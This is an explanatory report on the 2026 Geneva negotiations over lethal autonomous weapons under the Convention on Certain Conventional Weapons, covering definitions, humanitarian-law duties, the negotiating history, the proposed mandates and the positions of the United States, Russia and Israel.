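# Why the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding limits on autonomous weapons in 2026, and where China stood

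## What autonomous weapons are and where states negotiate about them

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision for each attack. Diplomats call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", while campaigners call them "killer robots". Since 2014 governments have discussed whether to restrict them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that limits particular arms such as mines and incendiary bombs. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention met in Geneva to decide what to do after twelve years of talks. Nearly 100 countries supported binding rules and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist*. The parties agreed to two more years of negotiations, which need not end in a treaty.

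### The weapons

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, and *What are LAWS?*, a page by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), does not impose one. In an informal note, UNODA (2023) broadly described them as weapons that use autonomy to select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the law of war, takes the same approach. Its definition, which appears in PIR Center's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024), a chapter from a Russian research institute, says that selecting a target includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it, and that attacking includes using force against, neutralising, damaging or destroying it. Some governments, including Russia's, prefer much narrower definitions.

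The words "once activated" matter because people still design an autonomous weapon, set the type of target and the search area, and launch it. After that, nobody looks at a particular object and decides to hit it. A commander may know at launch that the weapon will attack a tank in a given valley within the hour, but not which tank, exactly when, or what will be beside it.

A remotely piloted drone therefore falls outside the definition, because a human operator chooses the targets and decides when to fire. The drone can still navigate by itself, since autonomy, as PIR Center stresses, belongs to single functions of a machine. Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the definition. UNODA's example is a computer vision system that draws an operator's attention to notable objects but cannot act against them. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a person who approves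 each recommendation within seconds may be deciding very little. States disagree about how much human control is enough, among other things.

A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence, since fixed rules can be enough. UNODA counts landmines among the weapons with autonomous functions because an armed mine reacts to its trigger with nobody watching. AI lets a weapon recognise more things and adjust to changing circumstances.

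Three examples show which weapons count as autonomous. The first is a loitering munition that homes on radar, in effect a small flying bomb that waits for its target. A crew launches it towards an area where it expects enemy air defences. The munition circles there until it detects a signal from the type of radar it is designed to attack, then dives onto the source. It is an autonomous weapon because the crew chose the area and the type of target, but not the specific radar or the moment of attack. Loitering munitions first emerged in the 1980s, according to UNODA. In other models an operator on the ground picks the target, so those are not autonomous weapons, even if they look much the same.

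A ship's close-in defence gun is its last protection against incoming missiles. The gun's radar detects and tracks incoming objects, its computer uses their speed and heading to identify threats, and in automatic mode it opens fire on them. The crew has only seconds, too little time to weigh each shot, so it decides only whether to switch the automatic mode on or off. Few people object to such a gun, since it shoots at missiles, mostly over open water. But it selects and attacks targets without a human decision for each attack, so a broad definition of autonomous weapons covers it along with the weapons that campaigners fear most. Any treaty that uses that definition has to specify how it applies to the gun.

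A small drone that steers itself on its final approach is the hardest of the three to classify. An operator flies it by video link and marks a vehicle on the screen. When the link fails, close to the ground or under jamming, the drone uses its camera and software to track the marked vehicle and steer into it. A person chose this target, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. It would become one if its software were changed to let it look for another vehicle after losing the first, and that change need not be visible from the outside.

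### The duties of an attacker

Humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs the use of all these weapons, and three of its duties come up often in the debate. Distinction requires an attacker to target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precaution requires an attacker to take every feasible step to spare civilians, including checking what the target is and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

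Autonomous weapons can meet some of these duties more easily than others, as the radar-homing munition shows. Its receiver can tell an air-defence radar from a bus, so distinction is fairly easy. Proportionality is harder because it depends on who is near the radar when the munition strikes, which the receiver cannot detect. When the targets are people, even distinction is difficult. Klare (2018), in *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban 'Killer Robots'*, asked whether a machine could tell an enemy who still poses a threat from one too badly wounded to fight. Supporters of the technology answer that autonomous systems could react faster than people and make fewer mistakes, as The Jerusalem Post reports.

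Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, also requires its parties to review new weapons when they study, develop, acquire or adopt them. In a weapons review, a state checks whether using the weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out its own review.

### How the Convention works

The United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) covers weapons that, in the words of its full title, "May be Deemed to be Excessively Injurious or to Have Indiscriminate Effects". Its main text contains almost no rules about weapons. Those are in five protocols, separate treaties attached to it, which deal with fragments that X-rays cannot detect; mines and booby traps; incendiary weapons; blinding lasers; and the unexploded ordnance that wars leave behind. The favourite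 among advocates of a treaty on autonomous weapons is the protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995. UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* cites it as an example of a ban that came before anyone had used the weapon.

A protocol binds only the states that accept it. A country joining the Convention must accept at least two protocols, and a new protocol enters into force six months after the twentieth state has consented to it. In July 2023 the Convention had 126 parties, by UNODA's count. Of these, 119 had accepted the protocol on undetectable fragments, but only 97 had accepted the one on explosive remnants of war. By November 2026 the Convention had 128 parties, according to the Russian daily Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ* (2026).

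A government that dislikes a proposed protocol can thus let others adopt it and stay outside, or it can block it. The parties decide by consensus, so a single formal objection can stop a protocol or even the talks that might lead to one. The Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, contrasts this with majority voting in the UN General Assembly. It judges that the consensus rule was clearly important to member states when they chose where to discuss autonomous weapons. The United Nations text does not use the word "consensus" in Article 8, which covers new protocols. Under that article, a majority of the parties, numbering at least eighteen, can have a conference called, and the conference "may agree upon" protocols. The parties established the consensus requirement through their practice and wrote it into their instructions for the talks on autonomous weapons.

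Such an instruction is called a mandate. It tells a negotiating body what to produce, by when, and whether the result is to be binding. Much of the diplomacy about autonomous weapons has been a dispute over the wording of mandates, because a body told only to "consider" something has no authority to negotiate a treaty about it. The parties to the Convention grant mandates at their full meetings, which are normally held once a year. About every five years, a larger Review Conference examines the whole Convention and sets its future work.

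Between these meetings, the Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group) does the work. Most of the experts are government officials. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that the group is "open-ended", meaning that every party may take part, and that other states, international organisations and campaign groups may also attend. The group usually meets for ten days a year and adopts its reports by consensus, so an objector can block a proposal there or later, when the parties meet.

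### From the first talks to the 2026 conference

The subject reached the Convention through Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who warned about autonomous weapons in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. Later that year, the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts, which took place over four days in May 2014 under a French chair. Two more followed in 2015 and 2016, according to UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*. The three meetings were meant only to improve the participants' understanding of the weapons.

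The Fifth Review Conference created the expert group on 16 December 2016. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) provided for ten days of meetings in 2017, the first of which depended on funding, but the group met for only five days. Its mandate was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin write that the parties deliberately kept the mandate broad because, after three years of talks, they still had very different views of what the problem was.

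States in the new group first clashed openly over a treaty in August 2018. Joshua Dorosin, a legal adviser at the US State Department, told the group that it was "premature" to negotiate a binding instrument, a political declaration or a code of conduct. Klare reported at the time that Israel, Russia and South Korea also rejected both a legal ban and a declaration. The group could recommend only that the talks continue.

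What it could agree on was a set of principles. It affirmed ten in 2018 and added one in 2019, and the annual meeting of the parties adopted all eleven in November 2019. They are short and have no legal force:

- (a) Humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, including autonomous ones.
- (b) Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines.
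- (c) The interaction between human and machine, which may take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life, should ensure that its use is lawful.
- (d) States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible human chain of command.
- (e) States must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon.
- (f) Developers and buyers should consider safeguards against hacking, and the risk that the weapons spread or reach terrorists.
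- (g) Risk assessment belongs in design, testing and deployment.
- (h) States should consider how the technology might help them comply with the law.
- (i) Policy should not treat the technology as if it were human.
- (j) Policy should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
- (k) The Convention is an appropriate place to deal with the subject, because it seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian concerns.

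Every government could accept this list because it accommodates their different positions. A state that considers existing law sufficient can point to (a) and (e), and one that sees military autonomy as a way to protect civilians can point to (h). States that want a treaty can point to (b) and (c), although (c) does not specify how much a human must do. Principle (c), added in 2019, comes closest to the question of human control. States at the same November meeting could not agree to begin work on a legal instrument, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group.

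Supporters of a treaty then looked to the Sixth Review Conference of December 2021. The expert group met for twenty days that year to prepare for it but adopted no substantive report. Klare (2022) wrote in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* that the group had reportedly made significant progress towards a draft ban before Russia and other opponents stopped it from submitting a report. The conference affirmed that no one may use an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use. But the day before it closed, Acheson (2021) reported in a campaigner's bulletin, *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 12*, that the compromise text contained no mandate to negotiate. The expert group got ten more days in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". By then the United States and Russia were advocating a code of conduct, according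 to Klare. Washington now supported the kind of non-binding text it had called premature in 2018, but still refused a binding one. Brazil, Chile and Mexico announced that they were willing to seek a treaty elsewhere.

The parties' proposals in 2022 were still far apart. Eleven states, including Argentina, the Philippines and Nigeria, submitted a complete draft of a sixth protocol. The United States, with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, submitted a paper on principles and good practices. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists options ranging from legally binding instruments to no further legal measures, without endorsing any of them.

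Pressure from outside the Convention grew in 2023. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had called for a ban since 2018, recommended in his policy paper *A New Agenda for Peace* that states conclude a binding treaty by 2026. According to UNODA's summary, the treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot be used lawfully, and would regulate all others. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach. The recommendation did not bind states, but its deadline fell in the same year as the next Review Conference.

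In November 2023 the parties gave the expert group its most specific mandate so far, which was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Elements are the parts of a text, such as a definition, a prohibition or a requirement of human control. The words "without prejudging its nature" made agreement possible because they left open whether the elements would go into a treaty or into a declaration without legal force. Governments that wanted opposite results worked on the same draft and postponed that question. The group was to report to the Seventh Review Conference and to finish "preferably before the end of 2025", according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025).

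The expert group did not finish by then. The parties' annual meeting in November 2025, where governments could have reviewed progress, shrank from three days to one. In September, none of three regional groups of states had been able to name a candidate to chair it. Uganda's deputy ambassador eventually took the post on the understanding that there would be no general debate, and the parties used the day for administrative decisions. They scheduled two last sessions of the expert group, in March and from 31 August to 4 September 2026, and set the Review Conference for 16 to 20 November. Delegates were still working on the wording of the final decision during the last night, and the conference ended at about five o'clock on the morning of Saturday 21 November, Kommersant reported.

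## What states proposed in November 2026 and what they adopted

At the Review Conference, the parties had to agree on a new mandate for the expert group, whose old one ended in 2026. None of the main proposals would by itself have banned autonomous weapons. The parties disagreed about whether delegates should negotiate a text or keep discussing one, whether the result should bind states, when the work should end, and whether the text should contain prohibitions. The United States, Russia and Israel all opposed binding rules but differed in what else they refused.

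### The proposals

Before the conference opened on 16 November, governments and conference officials proposed mandates ranging from producing a draft treaty within a year to holding five years of talks on a non-binding text.

| Proposed by | Task | Time allowed | Legal force of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiate a draft protocol | 25 days, all in 2027 | Binding |
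| 50 states, in a call led by Ireland on 22 October | Negotiate under a "strict" mandate | 25 days in 2027, in the Ireland-led text | Binding, in that text |
| The chair of the committee responsible for the mandate | Negotiate a draft protocol | 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 | Binding |
| Britain, France and Germany | Negotiate an instrument | Not reported | Left open |
| United States | Hold talks towards an agreement | Five years | Non-binding |

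Much of the detail comes from Magnus Løvold, who supports a treaty and works for the Lex International Fund, a philanthropic fund. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the seven countries wanted three sessions in Geneva, with a draft protocol ready for the parties' annual meeting later in 2027. Their text did not specify any weapon to prohibit or restrict. The negotiators were to build on the elements in the expert group's report. The group had adopted that report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to the preparatory committee.

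It is less clear what the 50 states called for. The Guardian reported their call on 6 November, and Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of that article, lists Ireland, Italy, Brazil, Mexico, France and Germany among the signatories. The summary attributes the 25 days of negotiation to "the Ireland-led group". Those details match the seven countries' proposal exactly, and Ireland belonged to both groups, so the 50 states were probably supporting a timetable that seven of them had already proposed. It is doubtful that all 50 wanted a treaty text within the year, since France and Germany also backed a much looser proposal.

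Elmer Schialer of Peru, the incoming chair of the conference's Main Committee II, proposed the two-year mandate on 23 October. (Julien Thöni of Switzerland presided over the conference as a whole.) *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) described it as a one-year extension of the seven countries' deadline. The mandate also gave negotiators 30 meeting days instead of 25. Treaty supporters had reason to want a tighter mandate. Egypt had asked for a fixed timeframe and Norway for a strong mandate that covered prohibitions, while the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted the work done in one year.

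Britain, France and Germany proposed to start negotiating and settle the legal force later, according to Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch. She described their text to Reuters for *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), which The Straits Times published on the opening day. France had said that the expert group's report was a sufficient basis for a mandate to ban fully autonomous weapons and regulate those with autonomous functions. Britain, however, had not joined the call by 50 states and had argued in the past that existing law was enough. The European Union as a whole wanted an "ambitious negotiating mandate" and also left the legal form open, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026).

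The United States proposed a five-year mandate for talks towards a non-binding agreement, Reuters reported. The talks could have lasted until about the next Review Conference. Still, the proposal set an end date and an intended outcome, which was more than the United States had accepted in 2018, when it called even a political declaration premature. Asked about Schialer's draft, a State Department spokesman told Løvold that the department did not comment on ongoing negotiations.

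According to the Reuters report, Russia had not publicly stated its position when the week began, although it had resisted a binding agreement before. Reuters listed Israel among the opponents of binding rules but did not describe any Israeli proposal.

### How many states wanted binding rules

Reports of the conference give very different numbers of supporters because they count support for different things.

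| States | When | What they had supported |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | September 2025 | Negotiations based on the expert group's unfinished text |
| More than 70 | By September 2026 | Negotiations based on the expert group's text |
| 50 | 22 October 2026 | The joint call for a strict negotiating mandate |
| 130 | October 2026 | A new treaty on autonomous weapons |
| 163 | 29 October 2026 | A General Assembly resolution urging negotiations on "an instrument" |
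| 98 | Middle of the conference | A legally binding instrument |

The figure of more than 70 states grew out of a statement that Brazil read to the expert group in September 2025 on behalf of 42 countries. It said that the group's draft, though unfinished, was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a working paper to the parties' annual meeting that November on behalf of 44 countries. A year after the first statement, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number of supporters above 70. A state could join these supporters without asking for a treaty, because the 2025 statement referred only to negotiating "an instrument". Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian describes a Red Cross count of more than 70 as support for a *legal* instrument, which goes further than the 2025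 statement.

Not all of these states had a say in Geneva. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of them as parties to the Convention, just over half of its 128 members. Support for a binding text was higher by the middle of the conference, when the coalition published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That count is probably the basis for the "some 100" and "around 100" in the Reuters reports of 20 and 21 November. If all 98 were parties, they made up about three-quarters of the membership.

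The figure of 130, which Løvold took from Automated Decision Research, must include states outside the Convention, because it exceeds the number of parties. Automated Decision Research monitors governments' positions for Stop Killer Robots, so most of these counts come from a campaign for a treaty. They are still useful as long as it is clear what each one counts.

In a recorded vote on 29 October, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, called on the parties to the Convention to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold reported 163 votes in favour, five against and nine abstentions, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the same number in favour. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, but China did not. The wording helps to explain the size of the majority, because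 governments that wanted only a declaration could also vote for negotiations on "an instrument".

The Assembly had taken up the subject every year since 2023. It adopted resolutions in December 2023 and December 2024, and in October 2025 Austria and twenty other states introduced another draft, UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Such resolutions carry political weight, but the Assembly cannot use them to instruct the parties to the Convention, where a single objection was enough to block action by 98 states or by 163.

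### Russia's dispute over observers

The first dispute of the week was about who could speak. It began a few days earlier, on 12 and 13 November, at the annual meetings on two of the existing protocols, one on explosive remnants of war and the other on mines and booby traps. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) describes Russia's conditions for approving the agenda, the rules of procedure and the organisation of work. Observer organisations were to speak only in a single block at the end of the day, and "in a non-politicised manner", and the whole block would have to stop if any party complained of a breach. Other parties refused, and both meetings ended without an agenda.

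The conditions applied to every observer, including campaign groups, but Russia's complaint was about the European Union. The EU has attended as an observer since the first Review Conference in 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. A Russian delegate accused the EU of abusing its status "to politicise the discussion". Ireland, which held the EU Council presidency, answered that Russia was asking for "a prospective veto" over what observers said. Germany objected that a single delegation could take over the powers of the meeting's president. The United States, Britain and Panama also criticised the conditions.

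Before the opening, a senior Western diplomat told Reuters that Russia planned to block the EU from speaking. Russia's public terms were slightly milder and would have let the EU speak late in the day until someone complained. The difference might have been small in practice, because Russia could have complained itself.

On Monday 16 November, Russia also blocked the Review Conference's agenda, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported from the opening session. The conference decides by consensus, so the other parties could not outvote Russia. According to EconoTimes, the advocacy organisation UNA-UK said Russia's objections pushed the discussions into an informal format. The UN's draft report on the conference named no government as responsible for the deadlock.

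Russia's quarrel with the EU was evidently a motive in its own right. Russia had just made the same demands at two meetings about mines and unexploded ordnance, where no treaty on autonomous weapons was under discussion. The dispute did, however, use up time that supporters of such a treaty needed. The United States also opposed binding rules, but it opposed Russia in this dispute.

Delegates moved from public sessions to informal, closed meetings to draft the mandate, so accounts of who objected to which words depend on people who were in the room or waiting outside it.

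### The drafting of the mandate

A clear majority backed Schialer's two-year proposal at the start of the week, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. On Tuesday Pakistan said the conference faced a decision that "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention".

By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the draft were in square brackets, which mark wording that delegations had not agreed on. One alternative replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the verbs in the 2023 mandate. Another replaced "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". A heavily qualified sentence about the new text's purpose suggested that the text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary", so even a binding protocol might have changed very little.

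On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify humanitarian law, set out measures to strengthen its implementation and, "where appropriate", develop further rules. Løvold writes that nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was, since the Convention is itself a framework to which states attach protocols. *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes a draft Reuters saw that day, which asked states to "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures", and concludes that they would not consider binding rules immediately. The two accounts probably describe the same draft or close versions of it, but they differ in emphasis because Løvold still saw a protocol of some kind in the text.

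The conference should have ended at six on Friday evening. Russia repeatedly raised objections and proposed minor amendments that day, and Russian and American delegates gathered around Thöni as the deadline approached. One diplomat told Reuters that positions were converging, while another called them "very, very entrenched". Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, urged delegates not to leave "with empty hands". Brazil was one of the seven countries that had asked for a protocol within a year, so his appeal suggests that at least some treaty supporters now preferred a weak mandate to none.

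During the night they made concessions in stages. The "framework protocol" became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol", and then a similar instrument without that presumption. At about two in the morning, the screen showed a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".

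That version no longer promised a treaty, so its supporters had given up their demand for binding limits, the main point Washington had publicly opposed. Russia still did not agree, and reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

### What the parties adopted

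The parties decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They left its legal status open, so a later meeting would have to decide whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. The talks are meant to produce new rules within two years, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

This is a small step forward from the 2023 mandate, which asked the expert group for elements of an instrument, along with "other possible measures", and told it to take the Convention's existing protocols into account as an example. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, called that wording "a carefully crafted formula" in a statement by its Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The group now has to produce a whole instrument and not only its elements. It must still work by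 consensus, and nobody has settled what legal force the result will have. The verb "elaborate" is not new either, since the group's 2022 mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

Opponents of a treaty prevailed on most points. States dropped the protocol, the negotiation and the prohibitions that had been proposed in October. Treaty supporters kept the two-year period, much shorter than the five years the United States had wanted. A diplomat at the talks told Reuters that the military powers had raised many obstacles, but that a protocol was still possible and the mandate was short.

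News agencies and campaigners judged this result differently. Agence France-Presse was hopeful, reporting in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that countries had agreed to open a path towards an international agreement. Reuters called the outcome watered down. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, called it "an empty agreement", and Løvold concluded that states serious about legal rules would have to pursue them elsewhere. These judgements depend largely on what each observer expects from the next two years. A government that refused the word "negotiate" in November 2026 can refuse a protocol in 2028 under the same consensus rule. But the new mandate does not rule out a protocol, whereas the American proposal would have.

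The UN's draft report recorded that the conference had adopted a final declaration on 20 November and approved the expert group's estimated costs for 2027. It also put autonomous weapons on the provisional agenda of a meeting of the parties in 2028, but it did not show whether the parties had agreed on a mandate to negotiate a binding text. EconoTimes described the draft under a headline saying the talks had closed, but it published the article almost two hours before their scheduled end and about eleven hours before the final wording took shape.

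### Where the press reports come from

Many of the newspaper articles about the conference are based on Reuters reports. The Straits Times' articles of 16 and 20 November and The Jerusalem Post's article of 21 November are Reuters reports, and two items in the Russian daily Kommersant retell Reuters reports. When these articles all give the number of supporters as about 100, or list the same three opponents, they should be counted as one source.

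Kommersant's retelling also dropped some of Reuters' caution. Reuters had written that the United States and Russia "look set to oppose" the launch of negotiations on binding rules. The headline of Kommersant's Russian version of 16 November, *Reuters* (2026), stated that the two countries would refuse to negotiate limits on autonomous weapons. Reuters had attributed the plan to silence the EU to one senior Western diplomat, but Kommersant attributed it to the agency's "interlocutors". It also presented the British, French and German proposal as fact, without mentioning that the information came from Human Rights Watch. Kommersant's second item, published at midnight Moscow time at the start of 22 November, when it was still the 21st in Geneva, credited Reuters for the result and the number of supporters.

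Kommersant published its own long article later on 22 November. It said "several dozen" states were calling for a new protocol, while Reuters had given a figure of around 100. It also reported that Russia, the United States, Israel and a number of other countries considered the demands "premature and excessive", which is the newspaper's summary of their views and not a quotation from any government. The subheading was about why Russia and the United States had opposed a ban, but Kommersant described the proposed protocol as one that would limit or perhaps prohibit autonomous weapons.

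The Jerusalem Post's headline was similarly misleading. It said that Israel, Russia and the United States opposed "talks" about regulating killer robots by 2028. The Reuters text below it said that they opposed legally binding rules within a short timeframe, and that the conference had ended with a pledge of further discussions.

Løvold's reports are independent of Reuters, far more detailed, and the main source for the hour-by-hour changes of wording on the last night. He also took part in the argument, and Reuters quoted him on Friday criticising the draft as a way to keep talks trapped in a "dysfunctional consensus process". His quotations from the successive drafts are specific and fit the outcome Reuters reported. His account of motives deserves more caution, and he marks several of those passages himself as reported or as hallway talk.

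### What each opponent refused

Russia refused the most. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, publicly called it "premature" to argue that the time had come for "restrictive or prohibitive measures", the Associated Press reported. Her objection was to the content of any new rules, binding or not. The evidence that Russia also refused to negotiate at all comes from Løvold, who reports that the head of the Russian delegation insisted on having no instructions from Moscow to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. Delegates suspected a two-level game, in which a negotiator cites limits set at home to concede less abroad. The two expressions that Russia reportedly rejected at two in the morning had disappeared by half past three. Russia did accept further talks, an instrument as their goal, and a two-year period.

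The United States clearly refused a binding protocol. It had proposed both talks and an agreed text, but wanted much more time for them. It is less certain whether it also objected to negotiations as such. In October it voted against a resolution that urged negotiations on an instrument but left open whether the instrument would be binding. However, a vote on a whole resolution does not show which paragraph a government opposed. Løvold holds the United States and Russia responsible for weakening the draft in Geneva, but the specific objections he reports from the last hours are Russian.

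Israel's position is the least documented of the three. It voted against the same resolution, and the Guardian counted it among the states resisting a timetable for a binding instrument, according to Bot Mutiny. Reports from that week do not describe any Israeli amendment or objection at the conference. Reuters reported on the opening day that the United States, Russia and Israel all justified their opposition by arguing that existing humanitarian law was sufficient.

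## The argument that existing humanitarian law is enough

The claim that existing law is sufficient rests on an argument with four steps. The order below is a reconstruction, but Russia's published papers contain all of them:

- Humanitarian law applies to every weapon, whatever its technology.
- The duties in that law fall on people, who remain responsible for what their weapons do.
- Weapons reviews catch unlawful designs before soldiers use them.
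- A new treaty would therefore add nothing useful.

It is harder to say how firmly each of the three governments holds this view. The Reuters report in The Straits Times attributed it to all three but quoted no official from any of them. An earlier Reuters report, carried by bdnews24 (2026) in March, attributed it to Russia and the United States, "among others". That report also noted that hardly any specific binding standards for autonomous weapons existed, although states agreed that humanitarian law applied to them. The evidence that Israel held this view in November 2026 is a single sentence from Reuters. The United States combines the argument with a preference for guidelines. Russia has explained its legal reasoning at length.

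### Russia's version

Oleg Postnikov, head of the Russian foreign ministry's department for non-proliferation and arms control, discussed the law in an interview that the news agency Interfax published on 19 October 2026, four weeks before the conference. He said that international law, including humanitarian law, applied fully to autonomous weapons and already contained a wide range of restrictions. Russia saw no convincing grounds for more. He added that the law's requirements concern people, not weapons systems, and that Article 36, the duty to review new weapons, was especially important. Russia may not have taken a public position on the proposed mandates before the talks.

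Postnikov also argued that states could not sensibly discuss additional rules until they had analysed how existing law applies to military AI and agreed on terms, including "artificial intelligence" itself. This does not fit well with the claim that existing law is enough, because states might find through that analysis that it is not.

Postnikov was most critical of "radically minded" states that wanted an immediate ban, most of which, he said, had done little serious work on the technology. An immediate ban was not an option in November. He praised the report that the expert group had adopted in September, saying it took full account of Russian priorities, and wanted the dialogue to continue through the Convention's next review cycle, from 2027 to 2031. Kommersant, covering the interview, noted that the September report is not a binding treaty. Interfax separately quoted Postnikov as saying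 that Washington now categorically rejected any restrictions on the use of such weapons, though this is a rival's account of American policy rather than Washington's own.

Russia set out the legal position most fully in a paper it sent to the UN Secretary-General in 2024. It argues that existing law already forbids using autonomous weapons indiscriminately, disproportionately, against civilians, or without precautions to protect them. In its view, the person who plans an operation decides whether and how to use the weapon. The official who assigns the weapon its mission and orders its use is responsible for that use and must have adequate knowledge of how the weapon works. Developers and manufacturers are also responsible for their decisions. Russia adds that autonomous weapons can reduce human operators' errors and therefore the danger to civilians.

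Russia accepts that people should control these weapons, and says that an operator or a higher-level control system should be able to intervene and switch them off. But it wants each state to choose its own methods of control. The methods it lists include better reliability, testing in real conditions, trained operators, and limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use.

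In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, reduces this position to two propositions: humans must remain accountable for lethal force, and each state decides for itself how to ensure this. Under this minimal view of human oversight, a commander can meet the standard by planning the mission and keeping the power to abort it, without supervising every strike. Mako groups Russia with the United States and a few other "traditionalists", who hold that the law already binds states and individuals and that weapons reviews are the proper safeguard.

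### Unpredictable effects and judgements that depend on context

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts part of this argument, even though it calls for a treaty. Its main legal analysis, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), describes the existing rules as technology-neutral and says that they already impose strict constraints on autonomous weapons. Like Postnikov, the ICRC says on its website that the humans using a weapon, not the weapon itself, must comply with the law. The disagreement is about what the law requires of a commander who does not know what the weapon will hit.

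A commander who fires a guided missile at a tank can assess that target at the time. The ICRC argues that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon must assess in advance every strike it might carry out, anywhere in its area and for as long as it remains active. The commander must also allow for foreseeable changes, such as refugees turning onto the road. A person can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

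The ICRC compares using a weapon whose behavior the user cannot understand, predict or explain to blind firing. Its main examples are systems whose software keeps learning after activation, and swarms whose members interact in ways that can be forecast only as probabilities. The ICRC considers many such weapons indiscriminate by nature, which would make them unlawful already. It still wants a treaty to prohibit them expressly, because states disagree on what the existing rules imply.

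A dispute over the expert group's text supports that concern. In August 2026, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* urged states to keep a paragraph in the draft report that required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Delegates then removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", according to a Washington Post report that the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta retold on 27 September. The Post held Russia and the United States responsible. Its information reportedly came from Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, so this is a campaigner's account at second or third hand.

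Russia, however, had stated an objection of this kind in its own name. In a 2026 paper on military AI, it rejected "reliability, explainability and traceability" as subjective categories that do not belong to law. The same paper lists greater reliability among the ways to keep weapons under human control. Russia evidently accepts reliability as an engineering goal but objects to making it a standard by which others could judge its weapons.

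Even a predictable weapon can strike the wrong thing, because the legal status of a target can depend on circumstances. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by their nature, but a hotel or a bus becomes one only through its use, purpose or location. A bus that carries soldiers to the front is a lawful target during the journey and is protected again once it returns to civilian service, though its shape and heat signature stay the same. An autonomous weapon matches what its sensors detect against a stored profile of the target, and the ICRC doubts that any such profile could capture such a change in status.

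People are harder still for autonomous weapons to judge. A soldier laying down a rifle and raising both hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder the rifle and fire. Governments also disagree about what a white flag means. Belgium, Cameroon and France, among others, treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States treat it as a request to talk. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

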